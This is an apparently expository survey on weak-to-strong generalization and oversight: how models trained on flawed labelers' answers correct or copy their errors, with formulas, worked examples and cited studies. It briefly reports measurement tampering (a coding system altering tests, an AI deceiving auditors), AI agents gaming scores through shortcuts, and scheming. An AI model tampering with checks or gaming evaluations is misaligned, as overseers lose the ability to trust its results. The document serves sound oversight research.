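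Agreement between sources becomes informative if something limits how many of them can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that can check the reward for one state from other states, some of which give false readings. Suppose two states each report that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If at most one report can be corrupt, both must be right, because any other answer would make both of them corrupt. The argument depends on that limit, which the agent can't learn from the reports.

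### Why three independent labelers are enough

If the labelers' errors are independent, a developer can estimate their accuracy without any correct answers. Independence here means that, once the true class is fixed, one labeler's error gives no information about another's. Suppose there are two classes, and labeler $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ whichever class is true. Let $c_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect labeler and 0 for a coin toss. If labelers $i$ and $j$ agree on a fraction $a_{ij}$ of questions, then

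$$2a_{ij} - 1 = c_i c_j.$$

Suppose the first and second labelers agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then $c_1c_2 = 0.48$, $c_1c_3 = 0.32$ and $c_2c_3 = 0.24$. This gives $c_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so $c_1 = 0.8$ and the first labeler is right 90% of the time. The other two are right 80% and 70% of the time.

With only the first two labelers, the developer would have one equation, $c_1 c_2 = 0.48$, which many pairs of accuracies satisfy. Even with three, $c_1 = -0.8$ fits as well as $c_1 = 0.8$. It would mean that the first labeler is right only 10% of the time and that the other two are also worse than chance. To rule this out, the developer has to assume that the labelers are better than chance.

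Liu and colleagues proved a general version for any number of classes and for error rates that vary from question to question. When the labels follow the same error rates, three independent, informative labels are necessary and sufficient to identify those rates, up to a renaming of the classes. A label is informative only if its probabilities differ enough between the true classes. For a fault involving very large numbers, both reviewers say "correct" whether or not the code is faulty, so their labels aren't informative and the theorem doesn't apply.

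*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of methods for combining labels from many annotators, reports that pairs of annotators can be enough under further assumptions about how people err.

### How often labelers share their errors

The errors of language models used as labelers are far from independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Together they supplied about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, by the standard formula $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$ with $n = 3$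 judges and correlation $\rho = 0.56$. Measuring this required trusted labels for the same comparisons.

Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, however, the correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among models from one company. Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent evidence, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

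*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of the 15 scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a formula for the errors that agreement can't reveal. Let $p$ be the chance that a model is right on a question, $M$ the number of models, and $s$ the chance that a model that errs picks a particular popular wrong answer. The share of questions on which all the models agree on that answer is

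$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^M\big]\, s^M,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. Suppose three models are right 70% of the time on average, and $s = 0.9$. If every question is equally hard, they all agree on the popular wrong answer about 2% of the time. If instead they always succeed on 70% of questions and always fail on the rest, this happens on about 22% of questions. When a question has only two possible answers, $s$ is 1, so adding models doesn't reduce the second kind of error at all.

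### Errors that nothing in the question predicts

Unpredictable errors that are in the minority on every question leave the model's top answer correct, as the noise matrix showed, so the developer can ignore them. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how far this holds for each question. With two classes, let $\eta$ be the probability that the true class is "faulty" and $\tilde\eta$ the probability that the label is "faulty". The relative signal strength is

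$$\max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta - 1/2}{\eta - 1/2},\; 0\right\}.$$

When a fault is certain to be present and the reviewer misses it 30% of the time, this is $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. It is 0 for an empty-list fault, which the reviewer always misses, and for the snippet with a 60% chance of being faulty and a 42% chance of being labeled "faulty".

Where the strength is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't stop it. Under the bound that Zhu and colleagues prove, reaching the same accuracy takes about six times as many examples at a strength of 0.4 as at a strength of 1. Where the strength is 0 on a tenth of questions, no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee an extra error below 5%. Training on the labels as if they were right keeps the extra error to about 10% given enough data, so ignoring the noise gives close to the best guarantee possible with the labels alone.

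This condition can fail without the developer being able to tell from the labels. Suppose a reviewer labels one kind of snippet "faulty" 42% of the time. If the reviewer never errs, the best answer is "correct", but if the reviewer misses 30% of faults and makes no other errors, the best answer is "faulty". *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that even when the error rates depend only on the true class, and the developer knows how common each class is, the labels determine the best classifier only if there are two equally common classes.

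### A base model that already favors the truth

Pretraining gives a model information that doesn't come from the labeler. Zhu and colleagues took a network that had learned its features without any labels and fitted a very simple classifier to the noisy labels without correcting them. This got the best results at the time on a benchmark of images that people had mislabeled. A simple classifier on good features may be unable to reproduce the labelers' more unusual habits.

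The hope for language models is similar. If a base model already represents whether code works, learning to report that may take a smaller change than learning to report what this reviewer would say. This would break the premise of indifference, and if the training labels had no errors, even a slight advantage could decide which of the two the model learns.

When the labels contain systematic errors, the advantage has to outweigh a penalty that grows with every example. By the earlier calculation, with 10% of labels systematically wrong, a 1,000-bit advantage would be used up after about 2,130 labels. A developer who relies on the base model therefore has reason to train on few labels, or to leave out the questions the labeler is most likely to get wrong.

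The head start may also not exist. Krestnikov found that small models trained from scratch showed no bias toward the truth over a single coherent false rule. Pretraining on human text also exposes a language model to many examples of people making the labeler's mistakes, so for a common misconception, the labeler's answer may be easier to reach than the true one.

### Access to the model's internals

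A developer who could read the model's internal representation of the world would not need to rely on its answers. Probes are one attempt to do this, and neither theorem would apply to them because both assume feedback only on answers.

A simulator's internal activity may contain both its estimate of the truth and its prediction of the evaluator's verdict. If the developer trains a probe only on questions where the evaluator is right, the two quantities match on every example, and the probe may learn to read either one. To tell them apart, the developer needs examples with known answers from the disagreement set, or some other property of how a model represents truth that its representation of people's opinions doesn't share.

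## How can truth-tracking be measured when the truth is what is missing?

A developer who had the true answers to the questions a labeler gets wrong could train on those answers. Researchers who want to compare training methods therefore use tasks whose answers they already know. They train a model on labels from a deliberately poor labeler and use the true answers only to score the model.

### The performance gap recovered

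Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the usual procedure for weak-to-strong training at OpenAI. They train a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples. They then train a large model, the student, on the small model's labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three models' scores on the same test:

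$$\text{PGR} \;=\; \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak labeler}}{\text{correctly trained strong model} - \text{weak labeler}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its labeler, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same three steps and formula.

In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of them. A classifier built on a much better image network reached 64.2% when they trained it on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when they trained it on correct ones, so

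$$\text{PGR} = \frac{64.2 - 56.6}{74.9 - 56.6} = \frac{7.6}{18.3} \approx 41.5\%.$$

A smaller student network reached 60.7% accuracy when trained on the same labels and 63.7% when trained on correct labels. Its PGR was 57.8%, higher than that of the larger, more accurate student, because it had a smaller gap to recover. PGR is therefore better for comparing methods on one pair of models than for comparing students. It is also unstable when the gap is small. If correct labels would add only two points to the weak labeler's score, a chance change of one point in the student's score changes the PGR by 50 points.

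The correctly trained model isn't a true upper limit either, because the labeler may know things the model doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, averaged results over 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The weak labelers scored 79.2%, the students 82.5%, and the correctly trained strong models 86.3%, which gives a PGR of about 46%. They estimated that combining what the labeler and the correctly trained model knew could raise the score to 89.2%. Against that limit, the students' PGR falls to 33%.

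### Three models with the same accuracy

Because PGR is calculated from average accuracy, it can't distinguish a model that copies its labeler's errors from one that makes its own. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four possible answers each, and the labeler is right on 700 of them. The disagreement set is the other 300. Three models trained on this labeler's answers each get 750 questions right:

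| Model | Right, where labeler is right | Wrong, where labeler is right | Right, where labeler is wrong | Same wrong answer as labeler | Different wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 690 | 10 | 60 | 230 | 10 |
| B | 610 | 90 | 140 | 60 | 100 |
| C | 690 | 10 | 60 | 90 | 150 |

If a correctly trained strong model would get 900 right, all three have a PGR of 25%. Accuracy on the disagreement set is $60/300 = 20\%$ for A, $140/300 \approx 47\%$ for B, and 20% for C. B corrects the labeler far more often than A does, but it also makes 80 more mistakes on questions the labeler got right.

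A and C still look identical except in how often they repeat the labeler's errors, which is $230/300 \approx 77\%$ for A and $90/300 = 30\%$ for C. A's mistakes look like imitation, so weakening the influence of the labels might correct them. C's mistakes mostly differ from the labeler's, and it may not know the answers. When a question has only two possible answers, any wrong answer on the disagreement set matches the labeler's, so accuracy on that set and the share of the labeler's errors repeated always add up to 100%. This was the case for the 22 language benchmarks that Burns and colleagues converted to yes-or-no questions.

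Models that have never seen each other's answers often make the same mistakes, as they did in the test of Colombian law, so a model can repeat the labeler's errors without imitating the labeler. The correctly trained strong model never saw the labeler's answers, so it can serve as a comparison. If it also repeats 30% of the labeler's errors, C's 30% is no evidence of imitation.

Goel and colleagues correct for chance in a similar way. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and let $c_{\text{exp}}$ be the share one would expect if their errors were independent. The standard measure of shared errors is

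$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of questions. If the observed share is 94%, then $k = 0.12/0.18 \approx 0.67$. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

They also divided the test questions by whether the labeler and the correctly trained strong model were right. Where only the strong model was right, the students were right 71.9% of the time. This is a fairer test of truth-tracking than the whole disagreement set, because it leaves out questions that the strong model can't answer even when correctly trained. Where only the labeler was right, the students were right 42.2% of the time, so they had also learned from the labels how to answer some questions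 that the correctly trained model got wrong.

### Small models, hurried people and planted rules

These scores are informative about real labelers only if the simulated labeler's errors resemble real ones, which can't be judged from its accuracy alone. Burns and colleagues took correct labels and flipped as many as a small model would have got wrong. In different versions, they flipped labels at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest, or on those that the strong model was most confidently right about. The PGR varied widely between versions, although the error rate was the same.

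*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains how this can happen when a linear student learns to predict a number. The student inherits only the errors it can represent. In one example, the labelers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

Small models are the most common simulated labelers because they take little compute and their mistakes come from real failures of knowledge and reasoning. These mistakes are systematic, but they differ from the ones an expert would make. A student pretrained on human text can probably imitate people more easily than it can imitate small models. Burns and colleagues call this difference "imitation saliency" and warn that it may make their results too optimistic.

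One test of this worry made imitation trivial by adding to every question a sentence that gave the small model's verdict. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. When training included an extra term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, PGR fell from about 80% to 4.6%. A student that can easily predict its labeler's answers may therefore end up barely more accurate than the labeler.

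People's errors are more like an expert's than a small model's are. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used small models as labelers in most of its experiments, then recruited workers to write and compare responses under time limits. Ye and colleagues expect both kinds of labeler to make systematic errors, because the errors come from failures of reasoning or from social biases. But more time would remove many of the workers' mistakes, whereas an expert who has learned a false rule will apply it however much time they have. The time limits in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' study of misled reviewers have the same weakness.

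Human labels can also be hard to score. The workers followed open-ended instructions, which have no single correct response. For this kind of task, Ye and colleagues counted how often GPT-4o preferred a model's response to a reference answer, so GPT-4o's errors become part of the "truth" used for scoring.

A planted rule, such as Krestnikov's false algebra or the flipped labels on long questions, gives the researcher the most control. The researcher knows exactly which labels are wrong and can make the rule as easy or as hard to learn as needed. A rule about question length has little in common with an expert's mistaken theory, but an easily learned rule does share the danger of such a theory, which is that the student can predict it. Planted errors are also used to find real ones. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) describes a proposal to mislabel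 some examples on purpose and use a detector's scores on them to help set its threshold. This works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones.

Even among small models, the choice of labeler affects the result. Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from weak-to-strong training when their errors overlapped less with the labeler's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). Differences in accuracy between student and labeler explained much of this, but a correlation of −0.35 remained after they controlled for accuracy. A researcher who happens to pick a labeler unlike the student may therefore get a good PGR from a mediocre method.

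### Trusted and untrusted data

In practice, developers can often check the easy examples but not the hard ones. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, introduces four datasets with this structure. Measurement tampering means making several measurements look good without achieving the result they are meant to track, as when a coding system alters the tests instead of fixing the program.

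Each example consists of a text, several measurements and a hidden true answer. In the trusted part of the data, the measurements always match the true answer. In the untrusted part, the measurements can all be positive when the true answer is negative. Roger and colleagues call these cases fake positives. A method has access to the texts and measurements from both parts but never to the true answers for the untrusted part.

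One dataset follows the diamond example of Christiano and colleagues. Each text is a short Python program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault that starts with a diamond inside. The program then measures the greatest shine and hardness in the vault and checks whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". A robber might take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while other code fakes the right shine and description. Another dataset asks whether a program is correct and uses test results as the measurements. A function meant to add two numbers would pass the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 even if it only doubled the first number.

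The score is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a model that perfectly predicts the measurements but nothing else can do no better, because the measurements are positive in both cases. Average accuracy would be much less informative, because fake positives were only 10% of the untrusted examples in the diamond training data.

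Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond dataset. One trained a probe to recognize examples whose measurements contradicted one another, on the theory that contradiction is a sign of tampering. On a dataset of stories about an AI system that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditors, the best techniques did far worse than a probe trained on the true answers. Some probes trained on the trusted part of the data scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate the deceptions above the real successes. On the program dataset, no technique did much better than the baselines, and even training on the true answers gave a low score.

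The datasets test whether a method can detect tampering that someone else devised. Roger and colleagues wrote the diamond tampering by hand instead of training a system to tamper. They also put the test cases into each program's description to make the results easier to predict, a choice they call very unrealistic. Tampering that a capable system found for itself might leave fewer traces.

### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

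Another way to use the part of the data that people can check is to train only on that part, with correct labels, and hope that the model will also be truthful on the rest. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) use this kind of design in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. A method gets labeled examples from an easy task, such as judging whether one number is larger than another, and unlabeled examples from a hard one, such as checking solutions to math problems. The researchers keep the true answers to a separate set of hard examples for scoring. They also argue that standard test sets lack three difficulties found in real data, so scores on them can be too optimistic.

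Average accuracy can also mislead. Burns and colleagues trained models on chess puzzles that human players find easy. Training improved the models' average accuracy over all puzzles, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as before or slightly worse.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, looked at this in more detail. They estimated how hard each question in six datasets was from the answers of thousands of language models. Their formula, from educational testing, gives a model of ability $\theta$ the following chance of answering a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly:

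$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

One study divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighboring levels and less as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes it left the model worse than no training. The study cites earlier work with conflicting results, including one experiment in which models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

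Difficulty for models had little to do with difficulty for people. For example, the number of reasoning steps in a problem had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on one set of math problems and −0.08 on another. The important questions for measuring truth-tracking are those that are hard for the labeler but within the student's ability. If a question is hard for the student too, a wrong answer could come from ignorance rather than from imitating the labeler.

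Some hard tasks have no known answers to test against. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of training models to predict the results of alignment experiments, in the hope that they can then predict whether a model will scheme (secretly work against its developers) once it is in use. Researchers can measure how well the models predict the experiments, but they have to trust that this skill carries over to predicting scheming.

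### Hidden answers that leak back in

A method can also look better than it is if researchers use the correct answers while developing it. Burns and colleagues checked their results against the correct labels many times during development, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. They found that using the correct labels to decide when to stop training raised the PGR on language tasks by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping according to agreement with the weak labels.

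Research on training without labels can still use labels. A probe trained without them produces a scale, but its training doesn't determine which end means "true", so Canavan and colleagues chose the direction that scored better against the known answers. Roger and colleagues used the hidden answers to decide which techniques to include in the main part of their paper.

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a method's results can depend on the labels used to choose its settings, such as the length of training. The researchers tested five ways of training language models on weak labels, using eight datasets. All five beat the weak labels when the researchers chose settings with correctly labeled examples. When they chose settings with weakly labeled examples, the methods barely beat the weak labels, and the settings were no better than random ones. Training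 directly on the correctly labeled examples almost always beat all five methods, and for most of the datasets this took little more than ten examples per class. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) therefore counts weak supervision as useful only if it clearly beats training on the correct labels alone.

Holding back the answers doesn't help if a method can learn from its scores. The AI agents in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* did this, finding shortcuts that used neither the weak labels nor the strong model's knowledge.

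Some true labels are necessary, however, as Li and Cai prove with a small example. Each input has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, which are each +1 or −1 at random. A labeler answers $2u + z + v$, and the student can use only $u$ and $z$, so it learns $2u + z$. If the truth is $u/2 + v$, the labeler's average squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student is worse than its labeler. If the truth is $-u/2 - v$, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, and the student is better. The inputs, the labels and the student are the same in both cases, so no amount of unlabeled data can show which case holds, but a few true labels can. The number needed to choose between several labelers in this setting depends on the number of labelers, not on the size of the student. A fair test therefore lets a method use some true labels, counts them, and compares the method with training on those labels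 alone.

The answers can also reach the model through pretraining. Burns and colleagues think their models' pretraining data very likely contained simple science questions like those in one of their benchmarks. A student that has already seen people answer such questions correctly may easily overrule a bad labeler, but it would have no such help on a question nobody has answered. The AlexNet experiment avoids this problem because its image networks had learned from pictures without labels, and the students still recovered about half of the gap. But AlexNet's errors are a weak model's errors, so the experiment doesn't show how a student would respond to a labeler it can easily predict.

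## How far does a capable model correct its labeler's errors unaided?

A student trained on a weaker model's answers usually ends up more accurate than its labeler, though the size of the gain depends on the task. In the 2023 experiments that started this line of research, ordinary training closed about half of the gap between the labeler and the same student trained on correct labels on some tasks, and about a tenth on others. Even a small gain needs an explanation, because training only pushes the student to match its labeler.

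### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which share the same design and pretraining dataset but differ in pretraining compute by a factor of up to about ten million. For each task, they followed the weak-to-strong procedure described earlier, training the labeler on half of the data and the students on the other half.

The tasks were 22 language benchmarks, chess and reward modeling. The benchmarks asked yes-or-no questions about subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. In chess, the model received the moves of a game and had to give the best next move. In reward modeling, it had to predict which of two responses a person had preferred, on data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

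| Task | PGR from ordinary training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 20% even for very weak labelers, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence term, from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest labelers, above 40% for some small gaps | A chain of intermediate models |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the task's text, by about 10 to 20 points |

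Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language benchmarks but less of it on chess. For chess, Burns and colleagues therefore had the smallest model label puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labeled new puzzles for the next, with two intermediate models before the largest. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the student instead of leveling off as it had before. The same chain helped only slightly on the language benchmarks and not at all on reward modeling.

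Reward modeling is the closest of the three to how developers actually train assistants, and it had the worst results. Its "correct" labels are also people's preferences, so a high PGR there would mean agreeing with the raters, including where they are wrong. Extra training on continuing the dataset's conversations, without seeing which response people preferred, helped the students. Combined with stopping when performance on the correct labels peaked, it brought PGR to about 30–40%, but a developer without correct labels couldn't identify that point. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

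### The confidence loss

The largest improvement came from an extra term in the training penalty, which Burns and colleagues call an auxiliary confidence loss. Let $f(x)$ be the student's probability that the answer to question $x$ is "yes", and $f_w(x)$ the labeler's. Let $\mathrm{CE}(f, q)$ be the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for answering with probability $f$ when the target is $q$. The full penalty is

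$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) \;+\; \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. The first term pulls the student toward the label, and the second pulls it toward its own rounded answer. Together they are equivalent to training on the single target $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$.

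Suppose the labeler gives a code snippet a 90% chance of being correct, the student gives it 30%, and the threshold is 50%. Ordinary training pulls the student up toward 90%. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0 = 22.5\%$, so training moves the student slightly away from the labeler's estimate.

Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ steadily from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, the target can't favor the opposite of the student's rounded answer, however confident the label is. For the largest students, this happens about 13% of the way through training. The student therefore has a short time to learn the task from the labels, and after that the loss mostly reinforces the answers the student has settled on.

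The method slightly hurt the performance of smaller student models, and on some benchmarks it helped little or did harm. It also set the threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which requires knowing roughly how common each answer is and works only when there are few possible answers.

Nothing in the loss depends on the truth. The extra term protects the student's knowledge of the empty-list fault if the student recognizes the fault before learning the reviewer's habit, but makes it more confident in the wrong answer if it learns the habit first. This may be why the loss had so little effect in the earlier test that stated the labeler's verdict in every question.

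### How often students copied errors

How often a student agrees with its labeler gives a lower bound on how many of the labeler's errors it repeats. Suppose the labeler is right on 70% of questions. A student that repeats none of its errors can agree with it on at most 70%. If the student agrees on 80%, it must be repeating the labeler's errors on at least 10% of all questions, or at least a third of those errors, though it might have got some of these questions wrong anyway. Burns and colleagues found that after ordinary training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the labeler's accuracy, on all three tasks and at every model size.

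Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble learning the mistakes of smaller pretrained models from limited data. The confidence loss reduced copying further. In a few cases, the student agreed with the truth more often than with its training labels. The decline in copying may not carry over to human labelers, given the concern about imitation saliency raised earlier.

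Copying also increased with training. On reward modeling with a wide gap, accuracy rose and then fell well before the student had gone through the data once.

One of Burns and colleagues' smaller experiments cleanly separates the two kinds of error. It used the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for a set of science questions. Each labeler was a linear classifier that used only some of these features. The student was a linear classifier that used all of them, so it could reproduce any labeler exactly. The student barely improved on its labeler, and it agreed with the labels much more often than the labels were right.

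They then replaced the labeler's mistakes with the same number of random ones, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random errors to the labels of a classifier that used 300 features. The student was roughly as accurate as the 300-feature classifier, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

### Knowledge, limited fit and early stopping

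Researchers have proposed three main reasons why a student departs from its labeler.

The first explanation is that the student already knows the answers from pretraining, and the labels only need to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues found that for their largest models, a prompt with five correctly labeled examples was competitive with full fine-tuning on many tasks. They also used correct labels to train linear probes on the models' final activations. These probes averaged 72% accuracy on the base model, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Fine-tuning the model on the weak labels before training the probe raised the probe's accuracy to 78%, which suggests that training on faulty labels had made the true answers easier to read from the model's activations.

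The second reason is that the student may be unable to represent some of the labeler's mistakes, so even its best fit to the labels would not reproduce them.

The third is that something keeps the student from fitting the labels perfectly, such as stopping training early or penalizing large changes to its weights (regularization). *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) describes earlier proofs that a student that stops early can learn the signal in the labels before it fully absorbs the errors, and that a more heavily regularized student can make up for a labeler that had too little regularization. The practical evidence for regularization is weaker. Burns and colleagues tried several standard forms and found no significant improvement, perhaps because their students were already bad at imitating the labeler.

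### When a poor fit is a good sign

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned the second reason into a theorem. Their student predicts a number, such as the quality score of an essay. Its internal features stay fixed, and training adjusts only how it combines them. Let $y(x)$ be the truth, $w(x)$ the labeler's answer and $s(x)$ the student's. The student's remaining disagreement with its labels is called the misfit, and it is the last term here:

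$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-y)^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(w-y)^2\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[(s-w)^2\big]$$

The student's error is smaller than the labeler's by at least the misfit, which is the squared distance between student and labeler, if the set of functions the student can learn contains the truth and is convex (mixing any two functions in it gives another one in it). The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Training picks the function in the set closest to the labeler, so the labeler, student and truth form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student. The labeler's squared distance from the truth is therefore at least the student's squared distance from the truth plus the misfit.

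The earlier example with three features shows how this works. The labeler answers $2u + z + v$, and the student, which can use only $u$ and $z$, learns $2u + z$. Suppose the truth is $2u$. The labeler's average squared error is 2, because both $z$ and $v$ are mistakes. The misfit is 1, because the student can't fit $v$, and the student's error is also 1, because it learns the $z$ mistake in full.

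The result depends on the student being able to represent the truth. When the truth was $u/2 + v$, the same student had the same misfit but was worse than its labeler, because the part it dropped was correct. Similarly, when Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles and had the better model label data for the worse one, the misfit matched the accuracy that the student lost.

When the weaker model labeled and the stronger one learned, the gain was close to the misfit in simulations and in predictions of molecular properties. The theorem also gives a rule for choosing among students trained by different labelers: pick the one with the smallest difference between labeler error and misfit. This rule found the best student on two of three molecular datasets. On the third, it chose a student with an error of 5.0, while the best had 3.8. The rule still needs some trusted data, because computing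 the labeler's error requires correct answers.

The theorem's guarantee depends on whether the student can fit the errors, not on whether they are random or systematic. If a student can represent the reviewer's empty-list mistake, it can fit every label, so its misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. The theorem covers only numerical predictions. Charikar and colleagues expect something similar for classification, but note that the kind of error may matter there.

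### A student that learns every mistake

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*. They proved that ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels is always limited by either the labeler's errors or the student's behavior before fine-tuning.

In their main example, a developer wants GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate without becoming less accurate. A weaker model, Falcon-7B, supplies training answers that sound right but contain mistakes, such as naming John Wayne instead of Paul Newman as the star of a film. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 promised, in pirate style, to instruct the user and gave no rhymes. The original model answered the question easily.

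In the mathematical version, the student is trained to stay close to both the weak label and its original model. If the pull toward the original model is weak, the student's error is about $\tilde\sigma^2$, the variance of the labeler's mistakes. If the pull is strong, the student avoids the mistakes but also fails to learn the pirate persona. To address this, Somerstep and colleagues have the strong model rewrite the labels before training on them.

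The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about what the student can fit. In Charikar and colleagues' setting, the student must use one function from a limited set for all inputs, so it can't match every label. Somerstep and colleagues' student fits a separate distribution of answers to each prompt, and they measure its error on those same prompts. Because the label for one prompt doesn't constrain the student's answers to others, it learns the labeler's mistakes, even though the mistakes in their model are random and would average out if the student had to find a pattern across many examples.

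The results are therefore compatible. A student that can fit every label has no misfit, so Charikar and colleagues' formula does not guarantee any gain. Real fine-tuning lies somewhere between the two settings, since a language model shares its weights across all prompts but has enough of them to memorize many individual labels. The difference matters less for systematic errors, because an error rule that the student can represent persists in both settings.

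### How much depends on pretraining

Neither theorem explains where the student's useful features come from. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simplified model where the truth depends on a single direction in the data. Pretraining gives the student an initial estimate of that direction from unlabeled examples. If the student starts from a random direction instead, it learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. Training moves a student that starts close enough to the true direction even closer, as long as the labeler's errors aren't too large.

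In the limit of very large models and datasets, the bound on its squared distance from the truth falls during training toward

$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

The first part comes from the randomness of individual training steps and shrinks as the step size $\delta$ shrinks (the constant $G$ limits how large the steps can be). The second part comes from the labeler's mistakes. $\phi$ limits how far those mistakes shift the average training step, and $\mu$ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student toward the truth. The labeler's answers in this model are a fixed function of the question, so its mistakes are systematic, and more labels don't reduce the second part. Doubling $\phi$ makes the second part four times as large.

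This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that a student must stop there. In simulations, students with good starting points quickly overtook the labeler and then leveled off. With continued training, their error slowly drifted back toward the labeler's.

Yao and colleagues also tested real language models, using 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved during pretraining. They trained a simple classifier on top of each frozen model, with preference labels from a model with about one billion weights. Students built on the first 15 or so versions of Pythia failed to beat the labeler. Later versions beat it by a growing margin that eventually leveled off. A student's performance was closely related to how easily a linear probe could read the right answer from the pretrained model. So if a base model has no usable representation of empty-list faults, there is little reason to expect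 it to correct a reviewer who misses them.

### A student with no advantage

Most explanations rely on the student having an advantage over the labeler, such as more capacity or better features. Zeinalpour and Najafi asked whether the student needs one. In their first setting, the labeler and the student are identical linear models with the same training rule. The labeler learns from correct answers with noise added, and the student learns from the labeler's answers to new questions. Both train until they fit their data exactly.

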